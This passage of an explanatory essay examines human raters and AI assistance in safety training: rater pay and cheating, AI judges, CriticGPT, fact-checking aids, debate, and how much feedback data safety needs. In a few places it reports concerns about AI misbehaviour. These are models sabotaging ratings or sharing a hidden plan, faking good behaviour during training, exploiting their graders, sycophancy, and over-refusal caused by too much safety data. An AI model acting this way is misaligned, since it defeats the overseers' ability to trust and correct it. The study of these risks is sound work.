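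High turnover makes this worse, because raters who leave take with them what they have learned about difficult cases. Mercor had about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It ended the project early, then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of this kind of work, describes expecting 20 hours a week for two months and getting ten hours a week for two weeks before the project ended without notice.

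Mercor says that contractors choose when and how much to work. Data companies argue that they need tracking software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. Some contractors like the flexibility and the pay, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist or answer a union's survey. None of these accounts measures how many ratings were wrong as a result, but under the conditions they describe, even a conscientious rater would find it hard to spend ten minutes checking an answer.

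### Raters who ask a chatbot

Time pressure also tempts raters to use language models to do their work, which data companies strictly forbid. The retail expert whose target kept shrinking asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write prompts that they couldn't answer, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

In 2023, researchers estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to write text. Later evidence suggests the problem persists. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies, said they used language models for open-ended questions.

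Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some written by language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

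All these figures concern written answers, so they are more relevant to rubrics and corrections than to comparisons. None of these studies measured how often raters let a chatbot choose between two outputs, which would probably be harder to detect. The researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work, but a choice between A and B has no writing style, and a rater can easily wait a minute before clicking. Repeating items to check a rater's consistency may not help either, because a chatbot can be very consistent.

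Raters who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes. Suppose 34 out of 100 raters follow a chatbot that prefers the worse of two outputs, while the other 66 favor the better output by 60% to 40%. The worse output wins by about 60 votes to 40. A chatbot may judge some answers better than a hurried person would, but in that case the developer could have asked it directly, for much less money, and known where the ratings came from.

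Stricter enforcement against cheating can punish honest raters, because no detection method is fully reliable. Dagens PS describes a worker who denied an accusation of cheating but lost access to their account, with $3,000 of work unpaid.

### The people who read the worst outputs

People usually have to read examples of threats, abuse or encouragement to self-harm to teach a model not to write them. Raters deliberately provoked such text for Anthropic's harmlessness data. Using five raters per output to cancel out individual mistakes also exposes five people to the text.

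In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included psychological harm to workers who had to evaluate disturbing content, according to Bianet. The settlement also covered claims that Scale left waiting time unpaid, monitored workers' screens and wrongly classified them as independent contractors, so the amount doesn't measure the harm the content caused. A settlement also doesn't prove the claims.

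The workers who face this risk often have little protection. Only 23% of those in the union survey had health insurance through their employer, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that access to mental-health benefits was limited or nonexistent. Letting raters skip upsetting items is one safeguard, but those paid only for completed tasks can't skip freely. Raters who stay in the job may protect themselves by skimming, which makes their ratings worse.

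### Could users do the rating for free?

Chatbot users already supply comparisons without pay. ChatGPT occasionally shows someone two answers to their question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users often know the subject of their questions better than a paid rater would. But the company can't use repeated questions or questions with known answers to check how carefully users choose, because the users decide what to ask.

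Cai and Li propose getting the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. The company can then estimate how attentive each user is and train only on the choices of attentive ones. Cai and Li report that this filtering worked in their experiments.

It may take a while to learn much about any one user, though. If attentive users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, the formula for telling two models apart implies that the company needs about 263 choices to distinguish an attentive user from one who clicks at random.

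The method also relies on attentive users broadly agreeing on which model is better. A person who sincerely prefers the weaker model's blunt answers will look careless. If the stronger model is more flattering, people who like flattery will look attentive, and the filter will keep the bias toward flattery that probably contributed to the GPT-4o episode.

Users are least suitable as raters when an answer could hurt somebody else. A person who asks for a convincing scam message will rate it higher if it would fool more people, and the potential victims don't get to rate it. Users can tell a developer that a refusal was unhelpful, but somebody else has to decide whether the model was right to refuse.

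## Can AI systems replace raters or help them?

Another language model could judge a model's outputs in place of human raters. This approach, called AI feedback, is quick and cheap, and it spares people from reading the worst material. Developers can also keep their human raters and give them AI-written critiques, evidence or arguments, which is called rater assistance.

### Training on a written list of principles

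In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the new one, the researchers wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowd raters had written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticize its own answer, and it replied that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When they had it rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. They repeated this cycle, drawing a principle at random each time, and then trained a pretrained model to imitate the final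 answers.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons about harm. The newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues still used people for all the comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning.

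Crowd raters compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the model trained on AI feedback less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm. When it objected to a request, it also explained why, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant was often evasive.

The comparison wasn't quite even, though. Bai and colleagues told these raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older kind of model had learned from raters in the earlier project, who had rewarded evasive answers. Better instructions to human raters might have produced some of the same improvement.

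The researchers also tested AI judges on 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic staff had written and ranked. Large models that reasoned step by step before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. This shows that the judges agreed with Anthropic's staff, but other people may rank the answers differently.

Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is easier to scrutinize than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarize. They admit they chose the principles informally and suggest that a wider group develop future versions. A list can be too short, however. If a principle is only to choose the less harmful answer, the model has to decide what counts as harm.

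### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

Researchers at OpenAI tried to remove most of that discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give the example of raters who lacked precise instructions and favored answers about self-harm that included a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. Correcting this kind of mistake often means paying for new ratings.

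The researchers turned a safety policy into short statements about an answer that a model can mark as true or false, such as "it contains an apology," "it refuses the request" or "it criticizes the user." The best combination depends on the request. If a user asks for criminal advice, the best answer might apologize briefly and refuse without lecturing. If a user asks the model to classify hateful text, it should comply.

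A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer. These probabilities adjust the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

As an invented example, suppose the helpfulness model scores a scam script at 3 and any refusal at 1. If complying with this kind of request has a weight of −4 and criticizing the user has a weight of −1, the script falls to −1, a refusal that scolds the user falls to 0, and a polite refusal stays at 1. Mu and colleagues fitted the real weights to AI-written examples whose correct ranking they already knew, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. A developer who changes the policy can change the statements and refit the weights without collecting new human ratings.

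The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader marked 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%. The higher figure may be an overestimate because it comes from the same 518 answers.

A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that is high only when a model is both safe and useful, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. Mu and colleagues report that the rule-based model was about as safe as the one trained with human safety ratings but refused far fewer safe requests.

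This doesn't show that a model judges safety better than a person, because the grader answered narrow questions about a detailed policy while the raters ranked whole answers. A fairer test would give people the same narrow questions. DeepMind's Sparrow project used human judgements of separate rules, but it needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

### What is left for people to do

Both methods replace many ratings with a small amount of more influential work. A rater who misjudges one comparison adds one error to a large dataset, but a badly written principle affects every output the AI judge scores. Mu and colleagues assume that the people concerned have already agreed on a policy, so their method reduces the work of applying a policy but doesn't make it easier to choose one.

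By 2025, developers routinely used AI judges. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes people as providing input to train AI raters and judgements to evaluate them. As described earlier, OpenAI had a model rank answers against its Model Spec. Models can also score answers using the rubrics that companies buy from professionals. Once a lawyer has written down what makes a contract summary good, for example, a model can score thousands of summaries. These examples don't show what share of safety judgements still comes from people.

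A rubric may not be enough when the work is hard to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI safety research and used the same model to grade the plans. With ordinary instructions to the grader, training achieved 39% of the improvement possible with expert grades before the plans began to get worse. Adding rubrics based on expert reviews did no better.

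Ye and Benton got much better results when they regularly collected written reviews of the latest plans and trained the grader to reproduce them, including the reasoning. This achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert reviews. In a similar experiment on short stories, a grader that learned only from the expert's scores was much easier to exploit than one that also learned from the explanations.

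The expert in these experiments was a stronger Claude model, so human reviews might work less well. Training directly on expert grades used up to roughly 100,000 of them, and even a tenth of that would be about 10,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours of work at half an hour each.

### When can an AI judge stand in for a person?

Before replacing raters, a developer needs to know whether the AI judge is good enough. Its agreement with the majority vote is hard to interpret, because individual people disagree with the majority too. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, instead compare the model with a typical rater:

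1. Collect at least three human labels for each item. Different people can label different items.
2. Draw a random sample of items with three human labels each, and measure how well the labels agree. The researchers use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the AI judge's label and measure agreement again.
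4. Repeat this with new random samples. The judge passes if agreement stays above an allowed minimum in at least 95% of them.

The minimum depends on how much people disagree. If $R_{\text{human}}$ is the agreement among people and $R_{\text{mixed}}$ is the agreement with the AI label included, the condition is

$$R_{\text{mixed}} > R_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1 - R_{\text{human}})$$

If people agree at 0.4, for example, the mixed group has to stay above 0.34.

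Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, prompting each model in up to five ways. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, or 35%. With the best prompting method for each pairing, they passed in 95, or 47%. The higher figure is probably too high, because a judge with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck.

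| Judge | Datasets passed with at least one prompting method |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 12 |

Whether an AI judge passed depended more on the task than on which judge was used. Every judge passed on one of the text datasets, but none passed on those about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech. On the loneliness data, agreement among people was 0.90, and adding even the most compatible judge lowered it to 0.61. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that does well on most tasks will identify hate speech as people do.

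The test requires few human labels. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the judges that were more accurate than people passed, compared with less than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 111, or roughly 330 human judgements at three labels per item.

One of the datasets Omar and colleagues used was DICES, a set of conversations that a large group of people rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed when they required a model to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters. Gemma's result only means that it judges roughly as the crowd does, and the company's safety experts were often stricter than the crowd.

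Passing the test also means little when people barely agree with one another. In the simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

The test can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. If most raters overrate long answers, a judge that also overrates them will pass easily, while a judge that rates them correctly may fail because it agrees with the raters less often.

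### Do copies of one model make the same mistakes?

A common objection to AI judges is that a million judgements from one model are much less informative than a million from different people, because every copy of the model has the same parameters and therefore the same blind spots, which averaging can't remove.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues built an AI system that searched the web to decide whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded runs in the wrong format, and took the majority verdict. That verdict was still wrong for 12.3% of the sentences, and running the system a thousand more times would probably not have corrected most of those mistakes.

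But human raters share mistakes too. The average rater in the same experiment was right 75.1% of the time. If every sentence had been equally hard and the raters had made mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. On this task, replacing a crowd with copies of one model would have reduced mistakes.

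The objection is stronger when the judge is also a copy of the model in training. In Ye and Benton's experiment on short stories, the small model Qwen3-8B both wrote and graded the stories, and training achieved only 8% of the possible improvement before quality fell. Qwen3-8B may just be a poor judge of fiction, but if a model can't detect the flaws in its own writing, using it as the judge won't help.

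Jain and colleagues also worry that future models might deliberately sabotage the ratings. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against it. Copies of one model might also share the same secret plan, which is unlikely among a thousand raters hired separately.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues also argue that people should stay involved because they are right by definition about human preferences. A reader commenting on a summary of their work objects that this fails for hard questions, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own first answer. A quick rating may indeed be a poor guide to what somebody would want after reflection. But to find out what that is, a developer still has to ask people, or at least check an AI system's predictions against what they say.

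### A critic that looks for mistakes in code

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer may do better by using both. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a model that reviews programs written by ChatGPT.

To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic, so CriticGPT was itself made with RLHF.

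Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT also reviewed programs themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they found far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers think this was mainly because people made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), some contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT often reported bugs that didn't exist or were trivial. The contractors removed some of these false alarms, but their reviews still contained more of them than those of people working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the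 unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. OpenAI was then beginning to give its raters similar tools.

CriticGPT also found faults in ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of which was unrelated to code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that a rater had called "flawless". Where its critiques identified a problem, reviewers checked the answers again with the critiques, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

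However, the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, which were more likely to be bad, and some critiques may have led reviewers to mark down good answers. CriticGPT therefore probably didn't make reviewers four times as good at finding faults. The result is better evidence that a critic can direct people to the answers most worth checking.

The most important question is whether AI help makes people judge correctly more often. Leike described a test of this in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People tried to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did slightly better on average with CriticGPT's help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues would ideally have trained one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, but this was too expensive. They warn that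 a critic could also give raters the same new biases, which would make the training data worse.

### Helping people check facts

Google DeepMind's researchers ran an AI system 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed on a verdict as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the system was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

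People then had to judge only 15% of the sentences. At the speed of the first raters, that reduces the work from about 420 hours to about 60. But the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI system could help people with the difficult sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. Ten separate groups of about 70 people took part. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the system's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

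Showing people search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI might be mistaken didn't prevent the overreliance. One of the researchers explained in *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk given before the results were ready, that average accuracy isn't enough to judge an assistant because it can rise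 even though people make mistakes they would have avoided alone.

If safety raters mostly repeat the AI's conclusion, the developer pays for human ratings that reproduce the AI's mistakes. This is a strong reason to show raters evidence before a verdict.

### Sandwiching and debate

DeepMind's experiment is an example of sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this design, the AI system is better at a task than the raters but worse than experts. The raters use the AI's help to try to match the experts. Researchers can then practice supervising a system that knows more than the raters, and still check the results against the experts' answers.

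In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a language model were more accurate than either the people or the model alone, according to McAleese and colleagues. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long passages. The result was encouraging, but each question came with a short list of possible answers, and a rater reviewing medical advice has no such list of possible errors.

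In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments with human judges showed that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a story the judge hasn't read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard reading questions. More recent work on the QuALITY dataset, which McAleese and colleagues cite, found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

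One group in the fact-checking experiment saw a simple debate, in which one AI report argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. They didn't rely on the AI too much, but they were no more accurate than people without help, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored the reports, which were twice as long as any other group's material. The researchers also hadn't trained the system to argue both sides, and the reports didn't respond to each other, so this is only weak evidence against debate.

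Leike's talk describes another approach, training models to write answers that people can check. Researchers trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, a second to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell the two apart. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate. When researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But models trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than they could have, and nobody knows whether the method works on harder tasks.

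### How much more can an assisted crowd judge?

The fact-checking experiment gives the clearest measurement.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unassisted people, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people judging the 280 difficult sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw quotations judging those 280 | 91.3% |

Together, people and AI made fewer than half as many mistakes as people alone. Most of the improvement came from the AI, and adding people who had quotations removed about 29% of the AI's remaining mistakes. AI help therefore raises the limit on what a crowd can judge, but only modestly when the AI could have done most of the rating alone.

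Some of the last two points may have come from practice, because Jain and colleagues let people from earlier rounds take part in the final comparison. In a later round, individual experienced raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their majority votes with the AI's raised accuracy to 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. A developer with a stable workforce might gain as much from experience as from an AI assistant.

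These results also come from small tasks. The fact-checkers judged one sentence at a time, and McAleese and colleagues used short programs. OpenAI notes that some tasks may be too complex even for an expert with AI help. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was closer to what raters of AI agents will face, and its investigators could check only part of what their AI readers reported.

The benefit will also become harder to measure. Jain and colleagues could detect over-reliance because they had trusted labels that showed when the AI was wrong. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve. Leike expects developers to run out of experts who can provide them, which is one reason he recommends planting mistakes.

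## When do a few skilled researchers matter more than many raters?

Developers can get more ratings by spending more money, because they can write instructions for raters, split the work among thousands of people, and have someone else check a sample. Much of safety research doesn't work this way. Nobody can write instructions for noticing a failure that no one has thought of, and adding people doesn't help if they all overlook it. Deciding which outputs are worth rating and inventing a better way to train on the ratings are also hard to divide among many people.

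When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it had a great many feedback clicks from users but didn't require a test for sycophancy. One person who persuaded the company to require that test might have helped more than another million clicks. Similarly, three people read the code behind the experiment on persuasive wrong answers, and their work changed how much anyone should conclude from about 150 hours of human evaluation.

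When a second rater judges the same output, the extra judgement helps cancel the first rater's individual mistakes, but a second researcher with the same idea as the first adds much less. More researchers still help if they pursue different ideas, but they take years to train, and somebody has to judge which of their ideas are worth testing.

### Work that falls in between

A few people write the instructions for raters, and their decisions affect every rating. InstructGPT's raters were instructed to put helpfulness first, so hiring more of them would only have taught the model that priority more precisely. Testing a draft of the instructions is easier to divide among many people, because a developer can give it to many raters and see where they interpret it differently.

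Expert rating has the same form as crowd rating, so a developer can divide the work, but only among qualified people. It is also harder to check, because checking requires another expert and experts may disagree, as the psychiatrists described earlier often did. More money helps only while there are qualified people to hire and agreed standards for them to apply.

Either many raters or a few skilled researchers can matter more in searching for failures. Redwood's contractors found the injury classifier's mistakes cheaply, but only after researchers had defined the failure, built the search tool and made success easy to confirm. The contractors were looking for injuries, so they had no reason to report anything else. A researcher later found one of the most alarming examples.

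Running a rating project well takes a distinct set of skills. In a 2022 career review, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, listed hiring contractors, translating researchers' needs into clear instructions, designing interfaces, scheduling work and catching bad data quickly. It called the combination rare and compared it to entrepreneurship. One of its examples was Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, who had trained as a cognitive psychologist and volunteered to collect human data at OpenAI.

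### What researchers said in 2022

If a shortage of good ratings were holding safety research back, researchers should have been eager to pay for them. Two recent graduates tested this in the summer of 2022, while considering whether to found an organization to supply human data to safety researchers. They describe the result in *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* (L Rudolf L and Putz, 2022).

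They interviewed about 15 researchers, most of them chosen because their work required human data. They first asked each person about the biggest obstacles in their work, without mentioning data. They then asked about past projects, time spent and companies used, rather than about a hypothetical service, which people readily say would be useful.

Many of the researchers said high-quality data from skilled people was usually scarcer and more important than a large quantity of data. They had most trouble with subtle judgements, such as how true a statement was or how well a study was designed. One said that if they could copy any member of their team a hundred times to provide data, they could run many experiments that were impossible at the time. That researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better feedback, and had recently spent a month screening raters,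 adjusting instructions and writing examples for quality checks.

Someone at OpenAI estimated that about 60% of the effort on WebGPT went into collecting data, and that share stayed about the same after adjusting for the skill of the people doing the work. If an outside company had taken over half of the data collection, the same team could have completed about 43% more such projects. But an OpenAI researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task oneself, and staff felt that further improvements in quality required their own time and "could not be solved with money alone".

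The researchers also considered revising the instructions and examining the resulting ratings to be part of the research. They might discover from a first batch of ratings that they had asked the wrong question. An outside supplier can return the next batch faster, but the researchers still have to work out what to ask for.

Many of those asked what was holding back their progress on safety named a shortage of people, especially people who understood machine learning. Some also wanted experienced web developers to build rating interfaces. No laboratory said that human data was a major obstacle it would go to great lengths to remove, and those that had used Surge AI were mostly satisfied. L Rudolf L and Putz decided not to start the organization. They expected it to have only about ten people after five years, even if it did unusually well.

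Beth Barnes, who had earlier called for such an organization, replied that data quality also matters because some proposed safety methods need people to work with models in complicated ways, such as using a tool to search for failures. If raters don't reliably read and follow instructions, she argued, researchers can't test these methods at all.

Fifteen interviews can't establish what limits a field. The researchers often knew one another and had discussed Surge together, so their opinions weren't independent. The 60% figure is one person's estimate for one unusually demanding project. L Rudolf L and Putz were also asking whether a new company would find customers, and a researcher may depend heavily on ratings but not need a new supplier.

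One researcher said that feedback on code quality was impractical because software engineers cost too much. Two years later, OpenAI was paying experienced programmers to give such feedback for CriticGPT, and suppliers now recruit experts in many fields. Communication problems seem to have lasted longer, judging by complaints from workers on large projects in 2026.

### How much data will safety need?

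Jacob Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* asks a question that helps decide between raters and researchers. Hilton, who worked on the 2022 measurements of overoptimization, treats part of the safety problem as a problem of data quality. If the training data always favors the behavior people want over the behavior they don't, training at least rewards the right thing. He worries about data that is wrong because the task is too hard for people to judge, but also about ordinary mistakes, since a method that is perfect on paper could still fail disastrously if people carried it out carelessly.

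If making a model safe takes a lot of data, developers have to delegate the work to raters. They need to choose trustworthy people, guard against anyone who inserts errors on purpose, reward careful work and design interfaces that make mistakes less likely. Google's search engine is one example. According to a commenter, Google employs thousands of professional raters and trains them to apply a 200-page handbook on what counts as a good search result. If safety takes little data, developers can examine every item closely and perhaps even involve the public in choosing the data.

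A developer paying for 10,000 hours of work could collect 300,000 two-minute comparisons or spend about four hours on each of 2,400 examples. Developers can also mix the two approaches, and Hilton suggests asking how likely each combination of quality and quantity is to produce a safe model.

He gives several reasons to expect that less data will be enough. Larger pretrained models learn a task from fewer examples. Training happens in many rounds, and perhaps only the last few need very good data. Models might also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people. In the extreme case, a model already understands what people intend and only needs to be directed to act on it, which takes very little information.

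There are also reasons to expect that models will keep needing large amounts of human data. A reward gives little information about what was right or wrong with an output, and models that learn simple video games from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of samples. A model of any size needs some minimum amount of information. Replacing human data with a model's own reasoning means relying on material that people have checked less closely. Explaining the evaluation process to a model might help it exploit that process. And as models take on harder and more specialized work, people will have more to tell them about how to do it.

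One commenter agreed that safety might not need much human data but disliked calling it a data problem. The commenter argued that almost any method would work with unlimited perfect labels, so the real task is to find one that works with labels people can obtain. Researchers would have to design the model, the training and the data together. Hilton replied that several leading proposals, including debate, rely on ordinary reinforcement learning and would fail if the data were poor. Both are right, but the commenter's objection is a good reason not to expect raters to make up for a badly designed method.

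Another commenter pointed out that many models can fit the same examples, and that some would behave well in new situations and others badly. Hilton accepted this but considered it a separate problem. A third commenter worried that a capable model might already have its own goals when safety training began, and could use its understanding to fake good behavior. If so, a small amount of excellent data at the end might come too late, and feedback throughout training would be safer.

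The first commenter in the discussion hoped to need less than a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton answered that recent RLHF projects had used thousands of hours, and that developers would probably accept spending 1% or more of their training costs on safety, which would pay for over a hundred times as much feedback. A hundredfold increase from 3,000 hours would be 300,000 hours, which would cost $6 million at $20 an hour or $30 million at $100. Large companies can easily afford either, but keeping that much work accurate would be much harder.

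### Results from small training sets

Recent experiments support using less data, at least for failures that researchers already know how to describe. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), researchers attacked reasoning models before and after training them on safety examples. Between 19% and 38% of attacks succeeded before training, and between 1% and 2.5% succeeded after training on the full set of 40,000 examples. Training on 700 selected examples made the models about as safe.

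Too much safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small number of safety examples made models much safer, but more than about 2,000 increased these refusals. Safety datasets typically contain 20,000 to 300,000 examples or more. The paper's researchers built one of 2,400, chosen partly to cover many different features in a model's internal activity. They also included examples meant to prevent unnecessary refusals. They got the best results only when they combined careful selection with both kinds of example.

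Selection also matters for models whose parameters are public, because other people can retrain them to behave badly. *Pharmacist* (2025) found that the strength of existing defenses depended heavily on the quality of the safety data. The researchers trained a selector to rank examples by quality and importance for safety, and the subset it chose protected models better than those chosen by earlier methods.

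So few examples can work, probably because a pretrained model can already recognize many harmful requests and write a refusal, and only has to learn when to refuse. This fits Hilton's argument about capable models. But 700 comparisons may not be enough to train a reward model, which has to score all kinds of output. In the overoptimization experiments, reward models trained on so few comparisons barely beat chance.

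The savings are also smaller than they look. The researchers picked the best 700 examples from a set of 40,000, so they saved training time but not the work of creating the data. Their tests covered known kinds of attack, and a small set chosen with those attacks in mind could easily leave out other problems.

Small datasets can be inspected closely. At an hour per example, one person could review 700 examples in about four months of full-time work. That review would be worth doing, because one bad example in 700 is as large a share of the data as 57 in 40,000. The people who choose and check such a small set therefore have far more influence than any single rater on a large project.

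### Practicing on models that know more than their supervisors

Some researchers want to spend human effort on better ways of supervising models instead of on more ratings. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for this in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In her main example, GPT-3 had probably absorbed enough medical knowledge to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it produced likely continuations of text rather than the best advice it could give.

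Cotra proposed that researchers work on tasks like this, where a model may know more than the people judging it and no simple formula measures success, and find ways to get the model to use its knowledge to help. Sandwiching was one way to test the results. She thought researchers should practice on such models before much more capable ones arrived, and should prefer techniques that would carry over to other subjects.

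Cotra also thought this field could grow faster than more theoretical safety research. Much of the work would be engineering, managing contractors and solving practical problems, and a capable software engineer might retrain for it in 6 to 12 months. But the lead researchers would still need good judgement about which experiments to run. Cotra guessed that without Paul Christiano, one of those lead researchers, nothing comparable to OpenAI's influential 2020 paper on learning to summarize from human feedback would probably have appeared for another year or so. If she was right, one person's choice of project brought this line of work forward by about a year, which extra raters could not have done. Critics who think RLHF mainly sped up AI development would consider that harmful.

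Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected, but he thought the real problem was that nobody understood what was happening inside GPT-3 or how to make it apply the knowledge it contained. He had more hope for research into the model's internal workings than for improving the rewards used to train it. He also said that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so he argued that funders should describe the problem precisely and leave the solution open.

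Hubinger worried that researchers who tried to make a model useful for medicine would spend most of their time on details of medicine. He preferred to work directly on making models answer honestly. Cotra replied that working directly on honesty would probably lead people to correct errors they could already see, while the important cases were those where the model knew more than they did. Hubinger found this persuasive but still thought there might be a better way to frame the work. Both agreed that the summarization paper was a good example of what they wanted.

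One reader was less hopeful, comparing the problem to hiring a lawyer to write a business contract. The owner can't judge the legal wording, and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. The reader argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, and an owner who is also a legal expert still gets a better contract. Cotra's proposal also doesn't directly address a model that behaves well during training and acts against people later. She acknowledged this, but hoped that milder versions of this behavior would appear first and that researchers with practical experience would recognize them.

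In the later DeepMind experiment on fact-checking, researchers found out which kind of AI help made raters more accurate. They used about 700 people, which is few by the standards of commercial rating, and a developer can apply the finding to every rating it buys afterwards. The raters were essential, but their work was valuable because of how the researchers had divided them into groups and what each group saw.

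### Would a donor's money for ratings add anything?

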